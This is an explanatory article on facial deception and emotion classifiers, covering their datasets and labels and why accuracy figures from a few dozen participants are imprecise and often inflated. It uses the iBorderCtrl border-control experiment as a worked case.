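# Small datasets and accuracy claims for facial deception and emotion classifiers

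## What does a deception classifier do, and where does its accuracy figure come from?

A deception classifier is a program that labels a recording of a person as truthful or deceptive. An emotion classifier uses similar material but assigns an emotion, such as anger or joy. Developers have proposed deception classifiers for border checks, criminal trials and video sales calls. In *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) imagine software that warns a customer when a product is being exaggerated. A camera-based classifier doesn't need the body sensors or trained examiner that the older polygraph requires.

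A deception classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it labels correctly in one test on one set of recordings, often of a few dozen people. The figure depends on how the researchers knew who was lying and on which recordings they had already used to build the program. These limits apply even when a published accuracy, such as 75%, looks like a large advance over people, who detect lies only slightly better than chance.

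### From video to verdict

A 28-second clip of a witness answering a lawyer, filmed at 30 frames per second, is a sequence of 840 still images. The software finds the face in each image, turns and crops it to a standard position, and marks reference points (landmarks) along features such as the eyes and lips. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that does this and then produces several outputs. One is a list of action units, a standard coding of visible muscle movements (unit 4 is a lowered brow, unit 6 a raised cheek, and unit 12 a lip corner pulled up). Others include the direction of gaze, given as two angles for each eye, and one of eight emotion labels.

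Dinges and colleagues built a fairly typical deception classifier on measurements of this kind. For every frame, they recorded the angle of the head, the gaze, the strength of five action units, the apparent emotion, valence (how pleasant the expression looks) and arousal (how agitated it looks). The 840 frames become a table with 840 rows. They then reduced each column to a few statistics for the whole clip, such as its mean and its skewness (how lopsided the values are). This step discards most of the timing, so the statistics show how much the witness smiled on average but not when.

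Only the last stage concerns lying. A general-purpose statistical method takes summaries of clips already labelled truthful or deceptive and searches for a rule that separates the two groups. Dinges and colleagues did not try to train one large network to classify clips directly from pixels, because the available deception datasets were too small. Their emotion model could be trained on roughly half a million labelled images, but their deception model on a few hundred clips at most.

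For a new clip, the rule produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. In the competition described in *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), scores ran from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or above counted as a lie. Some systems also allow an "unknown" result for scores in the middle. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the lie detector for the EU's iBorderCtrl border project, which averaged scores between −1 and +1 over an answer. Initially, an average of −0.05 or below counted as truthful, +0.05 or above as deceptive, and anything in between as unknown. The threshold is a choice, and raising it means that more truth-tellers are cleared but more liars are missed. If a system allows unknown results, the accuracy figure also depends on whether they are counted as errors or left out.

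Some published accuracy figures cover only the last part of this process. In *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), two people watched courtroom clips and noted the dominant facial and hand gestures in each one. The program worked from those notes and from transcripts. Its accuracy of 60 to 75% therefore doesn't account for any mistakes software would make in detecting gestures such as frowns.

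### The leakage hypothesis

The best-known explanation of why a face might reveal a lie is the leakage hypothesis, which the psychologists Ekman and Friesen proposed in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). They argued that a liar has to hold back some behaviour and act out other behaviour, and can do this well only with the parts of the body he monitors. The rest may give him away in two ways. A deception clue shows that someone is lying without revealing what he is hiding; one of their examples is a smile that lasts too long. Leakage reveals the hidden information itself, as when fear crosses the face of someone who claims to be calm.

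In this theory, the face is the part of the body people can deceive with best. It moves quickly, and others watch it and comment on what it shows, so most people learn to control it. But it also moves fast enough that an expression can begin before the person can suppress it. The result is a micro display, or micro-expression, which is a fragment of an emotional expression or a complete one cut very short (ordinary expressions often last about half a second). Untrained observers usually miss it. Apart from these brief displays, Ekman and Friesen did not consider the face a major source of leakage. They expected more from the hands, and most from the legs and feet, which few people watch or control.

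They illustrated the idea with silent films of psychiatric patients, one of whom was playing down her illness. Given a list of adjectives, 70% of the observers who saw only her head ticked "cheerful", compared with 11% of those who saw only her body. They did not use the films to compare micro-expressions with ordinary ones. The theory also applied only to lies in which something important is at stake and, for the most part, the other person is trying to detect the lie. Their example of the hardest lie was a murderer's testimony before a jury.

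Some systems don't look for micro-expressions. Dinges and colleagues left them out, partly because the recordings in deception datasets have too few frames per second to catch them reliably. O'Shea and colleagues instead use finer movements called "microgestures", such as one eye going from fully open to half open. This movement has no meaning alone, but together with the next one it may be part of a blink or a wink. Their system follows 38 channels of such data and passes them to a neural network, which searches for combinations over time that separate liars from truth-tellers. Because a micro-expression expresses an emotion, looking for one requires a theory of what it means. Using microgestures requires no such theory for any single movement, but the approach still assumes that lying changes behaviour, through stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control or pleasure in deceiving.

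### Where the labelled lies come from

To train or test any of these programs, researchers need recordings for which they know the correct answer. These known answers are called the ground truth, and researchers get them in three main ways.

In a laboratory, researchers can tell people to lie. For the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D), each participant truthfully described a person they liked and one they disliked, then lied by describing a liked person as disliked and the reverse. O'Shea and colleagues gave their liars a false identity and a suitcase containing a forbidden item, such as soap powder posing as drugs. The instruction determines whether the label is truthful or deceptive, but it also means that the liar has permission to lie and little to lose. Other experiments let participants decide whether to lie. Dinges and colleagues had 101 people roll a die in front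 of a webcam and paid them in euros according to the number they claimed, except that a six earned nothing. The recordings showed that 59 reported their roll correctly, 27 claimed a better one, 6 claimed a worse one, and 9 never rolled at all. These lies were voluntary and could be checked against the recordings, though the most anyone could gain was five euros. *MuDD* (2026) introduces a dataset built on another procedure, the guilty knowledge test, in which a participant conceals that he recognises a particular item.

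People lie with more energy on game shows. In Box of Lies, a segment of an American late-night programme, a guest describes an object truthfully or falsely and the opponent guesses which. DOLOS, a larger dataset, comes from a British comedy show in which players defend improbable stories about themselves. The rules of the game establish which statements were true. The speakers are public figures, many of them professional performers, and they lose only a round of the game if the other side sees through a lie.

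Court recordings come closest to the high-stakes lies that Ekman and Friesen had in mind, but researchers have no direct way to know who is lying in them, so Pérez-Rosas and colleagues inferred it. After a guilty verdict, they labelled clips of the defendant deceptive and clips of witnesses in the same trial truthful. They labelled testimony in favour of a guilty suspect deceptive. They labelled a suspect's statements truthful if the police had verified them, and did the same for statements by people whom the courts had later exonerated. Each label is only as reliable as the verdict or investigation behind it, and it covers the whole clip, including any true sentences that a guilty defendant speaks.

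| Dataset | Setting | Participants | Clips | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MU3D | Laboratory | 80 | 320 | Instruction to the participant |
| Bag-of-Lies | Laboratory | 35 | 325 | Participant's choice when describing a picture |
| Suitcase interviews (O'Shea and colleagues) | Laboratory | 32 | 448 | Assigned role |
| Dice rolls (Dinges and colleagues) | Laboratory | 101 | 101 | Recording of the die |
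| Box of Lies | Game show | 26 | 1,049 | The object described |
| DOLOS | Game show | 213 | 1,675 | The rules of the show |
| Real-life Trials | Court | 56 | 121 | Verdict, exoneration or police findings |

### People, clips and frames

The table gives two sample sizes for each dataset, but there is a third. O'Shea and colleagues recorded 32 participants in interviews that filled 448 video files. A sliding one-second window (30 frames) turned those files into 86,586 rows of data. A report can truthfully give any of these three counts as the dataset's size.

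The number of clips in a dataset depends on how the footage is divided. Zhu and colleagues list Box of Lies as 1,049 clips, one for each utterance, while Dinges and colleagues list it as 25 samples averaging more than two and a half minutes. Dividing the footage more finely increases the number of clips without adding participants. For a program that has to judge strangers, the number of participants is the first figure to look for.

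### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1

Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier judges 100 clips, 40 of which are lies. A table of this form is called a confusion matrix.

| | Program's label: deceptive | Program's label: truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really deceptive | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Really truthful | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The program is right in 30 + 48 cases, so its accuracy is 78%. Its sensitivity, the share of lies that it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of truthful clips that it clears, is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Precision looks at the matter from the side of the accused: of the 42 clips that the program flagged, 30 were lies, which is 71%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

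F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A program that flags almost nobody therefore gets a low F1, and so does one that flags everybody, unless the class it is meant to flag makes up most of the data.

Accuracy is less informative when one label is more common than the other. On the Box of Lies dataset as Dinges and colleagues used it, a program that gave every clip the more common label would have been right 64% of the time. One of their classifiers, a neural network for sequences, reached 65%. Its F1 score was zero, so in effect it had learned which label was more common but nothing about how liars behave.

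### Training data and test data

A flexible enough program can fit its training clips almost perfectly by exploiting chance patterns that will not recur in new clips. Researchers therefore test it on clips kept out of training. With only a few hundred clips, setting many aside leaves fewer for training, so most studies use cross-validation. In the k-fold version, researchers divide the data into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. With ten folds, a 320-clip dataset gives ten rounds, each with 288 clips for training and 32 for testing. The published accuracy is normally the average over the rounds. Each round trains a slightly different program, and none is exactly the one a customer would receive.

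It matters whether the data are split by person or by some smaller unit, such as a clip. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used leave-one-out testing by clip, with 121 rounds that each trained on 120 clips and tested on the remaining one. Since the 121 clips came from 56 speakers, a speaker under test could also appear in the training data. Leave-one-person-out testing removes every clip of one participant before training. It is one kind of person-disjoint test, in which nobody in the test data appears in the training data. O'Shea and colleagues tested their interviews both ways, first dividing the one-second windows into ten folds and then holding out one liar and one truth-teller at a time. Accuracy was much lower in the second test. Only person-disjoint testing resembles the intended use, in which the program is used on a traveller or witness of whom it has no earlier recordings.

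### Expression, emotion and lying

To interpret an accuracy figure, readers also need to know what the program was judging. "The corners of her mouth went up" is a claim about expression. Anyone can check it against the frame, and human coders do so to produce the test data. Programs still make many mistakes at this task. The version of OpenFace 3.0 that does best on emotion has an F1 of 59% for action units on each of two standard datasets.

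"She is happy" is a claim about emotion, which adds the inference that this person's expression matches her feeling at this moment. The same version of OpenFace 3.0 gives the right emotion label, out of eight, for 60% of the test images from AffectNet, a large collection of faces. A label counts as right if it matches the one a human annotator chose after looking at the image, and Dinges and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on many AffectNet images. The 60% therefore measures agreement with annotators, not with what the people in the images felt.

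The conclusion "She is lying" requires the further inference that the behaviour comes from deceit and nothing else. A system built on microgestures skips the claim about emotion but still needs this inference. In one courtroom clip labelled "deceptive", Dinges and colleagues noticed that the valence score rose in the final quarter, and they suggested that the speaker was enjoying the deception. They already knew the label when they interpreted the measured rise as enjoyment, and an honest witness, relieved that the questions were nearly over, might have produced the same curve.

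## Why are accuracy figures from a few dozen people imprecise and often too high?

Suppose a deception classifier judges 32 people, half of them liars, and correctly judges 24, for an accuracy of 75%. If the researchers recruited another 32 people in the same way, the classifier might correctly judge 21 of them (66%) or 26 (81%). This random error lowers a score about as often as it raises it. Small studies also have errors that mostly raise the score. These arise when researchers choose among many versions of a classifier, and when they or journal editors decide which results to publish.

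### The margin of error with 32 people

If the people are independent cases, the test resembles tossing a biased coin. The program has some true accuracy p, the share it would get right if it judged everyone in the population. A single judgement, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent judgements has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

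standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an observed accuracy of 75% in a sample of 32, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook version, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed accuracy, so here it runs from 60% to 90%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of interval in simulations, and the Wald interval was among the least accurate. Its weakness is easiest to see when a program gets all 32 people right. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 32 people had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. It keeps every value of p that could plausibly have produced the observed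 result, and it works out the standard error afresh for each one. With p̂ for the observed accuracy and z = 1.96, its limits are:

(n p̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

The formula in effect adds about four imaginary people, two judged correctly and two wrongly, which pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%. For 24 correct out of 32, the centre is 72.3% and the interval extends 14.4 points either side, from 58% to 87%. A perfect score on 32 people gives an interval from 89% to 100%.

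| Judged correctly | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 51% to 90% |
| 24 of 32 | 75% | 58% to 87% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 240 of 320 | 75% | 70% to 79% |

Testing ten times as many people makes the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. If the true accuracy of the program that judged 32 people were at the low end of its interval, the program would barely beat unaided judgement. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) puts the average person's success rate at around 54%.

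Sensitivity, the share of liars the program flags, is measured on even fewer people. If 16 of the 32 people lied and the program flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity is also 75%, but with the wider interval in the first row of the table. The program might miss anywhere from one in ten liars to almost half of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to submit confidence intervals with the performance figures of medical devices that use AI, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). Academic authors often leave them out. When Anglin informally searched a psychology database for articles that reported performance figures for large language models, fewer than half gave any interval or standard error. Readers can often calculate a missing interval from the number of people and the number judged correctly.

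### Why extra clips add little

The calculation so far assumes that the program judges each person once. Most deception datasets contain several clips of each participant, and the program's results on clips of the same person tend to be correlated. When each participant plays one role throughout, as in the suitcase interviews of O'Shea and colleagues, a truthful man with a naturally tense face may look deceptive in every clip, so the program makes the same mistake about him each time. The results are less correlated if each person both lies and tells the truth, because a program that labels all of one person's clips "deceptive" is then wrong about only some of them.

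Let m be the number of clips per person, and r the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two clips of the same person. The sum of one person's m results contains m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p). Its variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent clips. A total of n clips thus carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

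effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a dataset has 100 clips from 25 people, four each, and r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 100 clips count as only 40 independent ones. For an accuracy of 75%, this widens the Wilson interval from 66–82% to 60–86%. Filming more of the same people hardly helps. With 40 clips each, the 25 people would supply 1,000 clips, which count as 49, and the figure could never exceed 25/0.5 = 50 however many clips were added.

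The clip counts of real datasets shrink in the same way. MU3D has 320 clips from 80 people, which count as 128 independent clips if r is 0.5 and 200 if r is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues list 1,675 clips and 213 people for DOLOS, which count as about 380 independent clips if r is 0.5, assuming each person appears equally often.

A stricter rule is to count only people. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) count 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about a new person. The formula also gives 30 when r = 1, but it gives 57 when r = 0.5. Someone who doesn't know r can safely use the number of people.

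Anglin found that a confidence interval for several texts by the same person needs two corrections: the effective sample size, and a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96, because data from only a few people also give a poor estimate of how much people differ. F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and appears in many deception papers, has no interval formula as simple as Wilson's. Researchers instead use a bootstrap. They draw people at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, then draw clips from each of them and recalculate F1. They do this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Anglin's simulations suggest that this version of the bootstrap is accurate when each person has a moderate number of texts, but gives intervals that are too wide when each has only a few.

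An extreme case is a lie detector for remote job interviews that Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023) tested on four people in *Detecting deception using machine learning with facial expressions and pulse rate*. They ran cross-validation separately on each participant's recordings, and accuracy was mostly between 75% and 80%, with a high of 87%. Since the program had already trained on other recordings of the person it was judging, these scores don't measure how well it would judge a stranger. Even a perfect result on four strangers would have an interval from 51% to 100%. No measurement ranked among the five most important for all four participants. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) notes the number of participants and criticises inferring from such a score that a face reveals deception.

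### Cross-validation adds error of its own

The coin-toss model describes a finished program that judges new people. In cross-validation, researchers train a new version in each round, and with little data the rule it learns depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the combined error by comparing cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on a large independent test. For brain-imaging data, the two commonly differed by about 10 points in either direction. With 100 samples, coin tossing alone would produce errors of about 7 points. (Varoquaux's limits leave out the most extreme tenth of results. By the stricter 95% standard, the coin-toss figure is about 8 points.)

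Because nobody knows the true accuracy of a brain-imaging classifier, Varoquaux repeated the comparison on artificial data. He generated two overlapping groups of points, set their separation so that a classifier would be right 75% of the time, and compared each cross-validated score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new points. With 100 samples, the errors were close to those for brain images. He also examined a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, in which the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. The two scores for the same entry differed by around 15 points in either direction.

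On average, a properly run cross-validation gives an estimate close to the true error rate, but a single small study can miss it by several points. In *Estimating misclassification error*, Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) ran 1,000 simulated studies for each of several artificial problems. In one problem, with 50 cases per study, the classifiers' true error rate averaged 30.9% and the cross-validated estimate averaged 31.1%. The difference between the two had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so a single study could easily be off by that much. With 100 cases, the standard deviation fell to 4.4 points. The researchers caution that such simulations overstate the spread somewhat, because cross-validation estimates how well a training method works in general rather than how well one particular trained program does.

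Measured accuracy also depends on which cases are used for training and which for testing. In *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024) used mammograms from 700 women with a very early form of breast cancer to predict which of them would turn out to have an invasive tumour. They repeatedly split the women at random, training on 400 and testing on the other 300. They measured AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one type of model, the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, depending only on which women were in each group. The ranking of the competing models also changed, and the best model from their earlier study no longer came first. Cross-validation over all the cases varied less, but its typical result became stable only above 500 women.

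Many papers report accuracy as, for example, "75% ± 3%", where the second number comes from the spread of accuracy over the folds. This margin is too narrow because any two rounds of cross-validation share most of their training data, so they are not independent experiments. In Varoquaux's simulations, margins of this kind were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been. Repeating the whole cross-validation with new random splits doesn't fix this. As Baygin and colleagues note, repetition shows how much the result depends on the split but adds no people.

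### Picking the best of many analyses

Random error turns into upward bias when researchers try several analyses and report the best. Suppose a team tests 20 classifiers on the same 32 people, and all 20 are no better than chance. Each score has a standard error of 8.8 points around 50%. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the mean, so the best classifier would score about 66%. With 320 people, it would average only 55%. In practice, the classifiers a team compares resemble each other, so their errors overlap and choosing the best raises the score less than in this example.

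Varoquaux showed the effect on real recordings. He took a well-known dataset in which a volunteer in a brain scanner looked at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second session. The scans could then no longer be used to predict the labels, so the expected accuracy of any program was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the type of classifier, the number of brain locations used and how strongly the images were smoothed. With all 12 sessions, the scores lay between 44% and 52%. With six sessions, the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A team with only four sessions that tried every analysis could have published an accuracy of 71% for a program that could not predict the labels.

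Builders of deception classifiers choose which facial measurements to use, over how many seconds to average them, what type of classifier to train and where to put the threshold. These choices can raise the score without anyone cheating. For example, a team that tries a longer time window after seeing poor test results, and keeps it because the new results look better, has used the test data to make a choice.

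Economists call this the winner's curse. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports an unusually strict precaution against it. The researchers developed all their methods on half of their 4,242 cases, and they plan to run the final procedure once on the other half after the reviewers have commented. This would hardly be practical in a deception study with 32 participants, since a test on 16 people would have the interval of more than 35 points shown in the first row of the table.

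### Selecting features before splitting the data

A less obvious way to inflate a score is to choose the program's inputs, or features, before cross-validation begins. A study might take 500 facial measurements, none related to lying, from each of 16 liars and 16 truth-tellers. Chance alone will make the two groups differ on every measurement, slightly on most and a lot on a few. The researchers then keep the ten measurements with the largest differences. With groups this small, the gap on each of the ten will typically be almost 0.9 standard deviations or more, which psychologists would call a large effect.

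The researchers divide the 32 people into ten folds only after choosing the ten measurements. In each round, they train on 28 or 29 people and test on the other three or four. Suppose that average brow height is one of the ten measurements only because the liars in this sample happen to have higher brows, a pattern that is useless for classifying anyone else. The classifier learns the pattern from the training group, and the people in the test group tend to fit it too, because their brows and labels helped to select brow height. If they had gone against the pattern, the gap across all 32 people would have been smaller, and another measurement might have taken its place. The procedure looks sound because the classifier never trains on the people it is tested on, but their labels have already influenced which measurements it uses.

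Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases with 50 features of random noise and two arbitrary labels, so an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy. When they selected ten or so features and tuned the classifier's settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was greatest in small samples, but some remained even with 1,000 cases.

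Vabalas and colleagues then tested feature selection and tuning separately. Selecting features on all the data, while tuning the settings properly, still produced a strong bias at every sample size. Tuning on all the data, while selecting features properly, gave accuracy close to 50%. Feature selection therefore caused most of the bias in these simulations, although they note that tuning could matter more in studies that rely less on selection. The bias also grew with the number of features per case. This matters for facial analysis, where a few dozen measurements per frame, each summarised in several ways, quickly outnumber the participants.

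The crudest form of the error is to test a classifier on cases it was trained on. Vabalas and colleagues illustrate this with ten random points, five with each label. A flexible classifier trained on all ten had an average accuracy of 81% on two of them over 1,000 repetitions. When it was trained on only the other eight, its average accuracy on the same two was 50%.

Another of their simulations contained a real difference between the groups. When they tested the classifier on cases they had not used to develop it, accuracy rose with the number of cases, because the classifier had more to learn from, and levelled off near 77% at about 700 cases. When they developed the classifier on all the data before testing it, scores of 100% were common in samples of fewer than 60. A perfect score from a few dozen people is therefore not strong evidence of a strong effect.

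### How nested cross-validation prevents this

The remedy is to repeat every choice inside each round, without the test cases. Nested cross-validation does this with one loop inside another:

1. Set aside a tenth of the participants, with all their clips.
2. Use only the remaining nine tenths to select features and settings. To compare the options, divide these participants into smaller folds and run an ordinary cross-validation among them.
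3. Train a classifier with the winning options on the whole nine tenths.
4. Test it once on the participants set aside in step 1.
5. Start again from the full list of measurements with a different tenth set aside, until everyone has been in the test group once.

In the brow example, the people in the test group no longer affect whether brow height is put on the list. If the link between brows and lying arose by chance in the training group, it will hold for the test group only half the time, and the score will fall to around 50%. In the noise simulations of Vabalas and colleagues, nested cross-validation gave scores of around 50% at almost every sample size. A simple split did equally well, as long as they set the test cases aside before making any choices.

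Nested cross-validation requires a lot of computing. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 combinations of settings, researchers must train 10 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 2,510 classifiers. The ten rounds may select ten different sets of features, so the final accuracy describes the method of building a classifier rather than any single classifier. If the selected features change completely from round to round, that is a sign that the method is picking up noise.

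The procedure removes a bias but does not reduce random error. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that nested estimates vary even more than ordinary ones. The procedure also doesn't help if researchers see a disappointing outer score, change the design and run everything again. Even if each run follows the rules, earlier results can guide later choices. Hou and colleagues make this point about their own work, in which they had repeated the analysis hundreds of times on the same 700 women.

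### Selective publication

Even if every team tested its classifier perfectly, the published figures could still be too high. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is 60% and that journals accept only results significantly better than guessing (a one-sided test at the 5% level). With 32 people, the classifier must get at least 22 right, or 69%. About one study in five would reach this by luck, and because only those would be published, the average published accuracy would be 72%. With 320 people, the classifier would need only 55%, so nearly every study would pass and the published average would stay close to 60%.

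Selective publication and careless validation should therefore both make reported accuracy fall as studies get larger. Vabalas and colleagues found this pattern in 55 studies in which researchers had trained programs to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size alone accounts statistically for about half of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was almost as strong (−0.64) among the brain-imaging studies alone, so it doesn't come merely from mixing different types of data. Varoquaux found a similar decline when he combined several reviews of brain-imaging research.

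Small studies may report higher accuracy because their task is easier, not because their figures are inflated. A small study may recruit 40 students from one university and film them in one room, while a large one has to combine recordings of people of different ages, made with different cameras at different sites. The large study's lower accuracy may therefore be correct. Varoquaux takes this possibility seriously but points out that very few researchers have tested it by running the same analysis on a small uniform group and a large mixed one. One team that did so, again in autism research, got better predictions after pooling data from different sites.

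The correlation alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and all of them may contribute. A larger sample also gives a program more to learn from, which should raise its accuracy if nothing else changes, so either greater variety or the loss of an inflated score must outweigh that advantage. If variety is the reason, the small study's figure would be right for students in one room but still too high for a buyer who wants to screen the mixed population at an airport.

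### Published accuracies for deception classifiers

These errors are likely in deception research. A 2024 review of automatic lie detection from facial features covers 28 studies, with an average of 52 people per dataset. Mean accuracy ranged from 62% to 73%, depending on the type of classifier. For a single study of 52 people, an accuracy of 73% has a Wilson interval of 60% to 83%. An accuracy of 62% has an interval of 48% to 74%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Averaging many studies reduces random error but does not remove any bias they share.

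The reviewers wanted to combine the studies in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise results, but none of the papers contained the confusion matrix they needed. In the earlier invented example of 100 clips, the odds of a flag are 30 to 10 for lies and 12 to 48 for truths, so the odds ratio is 12. The four counts also determine the ratio's precision, because the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/30 + 1/10 + 1/12 + 1/48) = 0.49. Nobody can calculate the ratio from the accuracy of 78% alone, because the 22 errors could be divided between lies and truths in many ways.

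Constâncio and colleagues reviewed 81 studies from 2011 to 2021 that used text, voice, video or other signals; 32 of the studies used facial cues. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, and 19 studies reached 90% or more. Such a range is to be expected when samples are small and studies differ in their tasks and ways of testing. The reviewers warn that the datasets and set-ups are too diverse for direct comparison, and that a higher score doesn't mean a better method.

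Two details of their list make the high scores less impressive. It gives only the best result from each study, and the teams often tried several classifiers. Also, only 13 of the 19 scores are accuracies. The others are AUC, precision or recall (also called sensitivity), and a program can achieve high recall by flagging almost everyone. These details don't prove that any particular score is wrong. Studies have continued to report very high scores since then. For example, *A Comparative Study on Face/Body-Based Lie Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports more than 94% on the courtroom clips, which show 56 people.

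*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent synthesis, examined 289 reports on programs that look for lies in written or transcribed statements and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%) after adjusting for datasets in which one label was more common. This interval is narrow because it describes the average over a whole field, and it doesn't make a single study of 32 people any more precise. It also doesn't apply to faces, because the synthesis covers only verbal statements.

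Loconte and colleagues' results don't fully match the autism pattern, because larger samples didn't always go with lower accuracy. Predicted accuracy was 18.5 points higher for online experiments than for offline ones, although the online datasets were typically larger. They suggest that more training data produced better classifiers, but the two kinds of experiment also differ in other ways.

Other findings do point to inflation. Researchers had tested only 24% of the classifiers on a separate dataset, and predicted accuracy was 76.4% in those tests, compared with 81.1% in ordinary cross-validation. Loconte and colleagues could not check for publication bias with the usual statistical methods, because machine-learning papers rarely report p-values for accuracy. They tried to limit the bias by including preprints and recording every classifier a paper described, not just the best one, but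 these steps cannot recover results that researchers never wrote up.

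## What did the EU border-control experiment with 32 people show?

The EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project on faster checks for non-EU citizens at its land borders. Before setting out, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard, while a deception classifier scored each answer. The usual evidence for the classifier is its accuracy of about 75% in one experiment on 32 people by O'Shea and colleagues. Accuracy was 96% in another test on the same recordings, but there the classifier had been trained on other footage of the people it was judging.

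### The suitcase task

The classifier is a version of Silent Talker, a patented system that O'Shea helped develop. Small neural networks locate the head and eyes in each frame, and a final network scores each second of video. O'Shea and colleagues cite accuracies of 74% to 87% for the original 2006 Silent Talker study, but Minkin and Brandner (2024) give 63% to 70% in *Borderline decisions?*.

For iBorderCtrl, every participant packed a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. Fifteen kept their own identity and had nothing to hide. The other 17 received a false name, a short life history and an invented relative in the EU, and someone working with the researchers put a forbidden item into the perfume box. The researchers wanted lies of different emotional intensity, so they used either a packet of seeds, soap powder presented as drugs, or a test tube presented as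 a biological hazard. Some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning such material into a weapon.

Participants then heard 13 questions in a synthetic voice while looking at a still picture of a uniformed man. A researcher at another screen decided when to play each question. Eight questions were about the participant's identity or a friend or relative who could confirm it. The liars answered these from a script they had just learned, while the truth-tellers gave their own names and birthdays. Any difference in behaviour may therefore come from the effort of remembering a script. A real smuggler who travels on his own passport would answer all eight truthfully.

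The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives 30 participants, while the text gives 32. Thirty is also the number left for training when the researchers hold out a pair of participants. Thirty-two interviews of 13 questions each should produce 416 video files, but there were 448, perhaps because the researcher could repeat a question.

The 86,586 one-second windows, each with 38 channels of data, come to about 2,700 per participant. If the windows didn't overlap, that would be 45 minutes of usable video each. *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) describes a later study by the same group in which similar interviews lasted three to six minutes. The windows must therefore overlap heavily, with a new one starting every few frames.

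### Person leakage

O'Shea and colleagues first ran ten-fold cross-validation on the windows, so each participant could contribute windows to both the training and test data. They tried networks with 11 to 20 neurons in the middle layer. The best, with 20, correctly labelled 96.55% of the truthful test windows and 96.78% of the deceptive ones.

Such a test is open to person leakage, the inflation of a score that occurs when the same people appear in the training and test data. Each participant played one role throughout, so the network could get a near-perfect score just by memorising which of the 32 people were liars. For example, if one of the liars has a drooping left eyelid, the network can learn from her training windows that a half-closed left eye goes with "deceptive", and then label her test windows correctly whatever she is doing.

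The overlap between windows makes this even easier. The researchers used 70% of the windows for training. If they split the windows at random, about 90% of test windows had at least one adjacent window in the training data, and adjacent windows share most of their frames.

For the second test, O'Shea and colleagues trained the model on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for the truthful participants and 73.66% for the deceptive ones. They give much the same explanation for the drop, writing that the model in the first test contained "some of the psychological properties of the people who it classifies", whereas in the second it had to rely on what strangers have in common. To their credit, they report the 75% in their conclusion and not the 96%.

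### Splitting by record or by person

Medical researchers face the same choice when they train a program to diagnose patients from many recordings of each. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate it with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Splitting by record gives an accuracy of 100%, because a program trained on nine of the slower healthy person's ten recordings has already linked 0.4 with being healthy. Splitting by person gives about 50%, because a program trained only on the other three people wrongly classifies this person as having Parkinson's.

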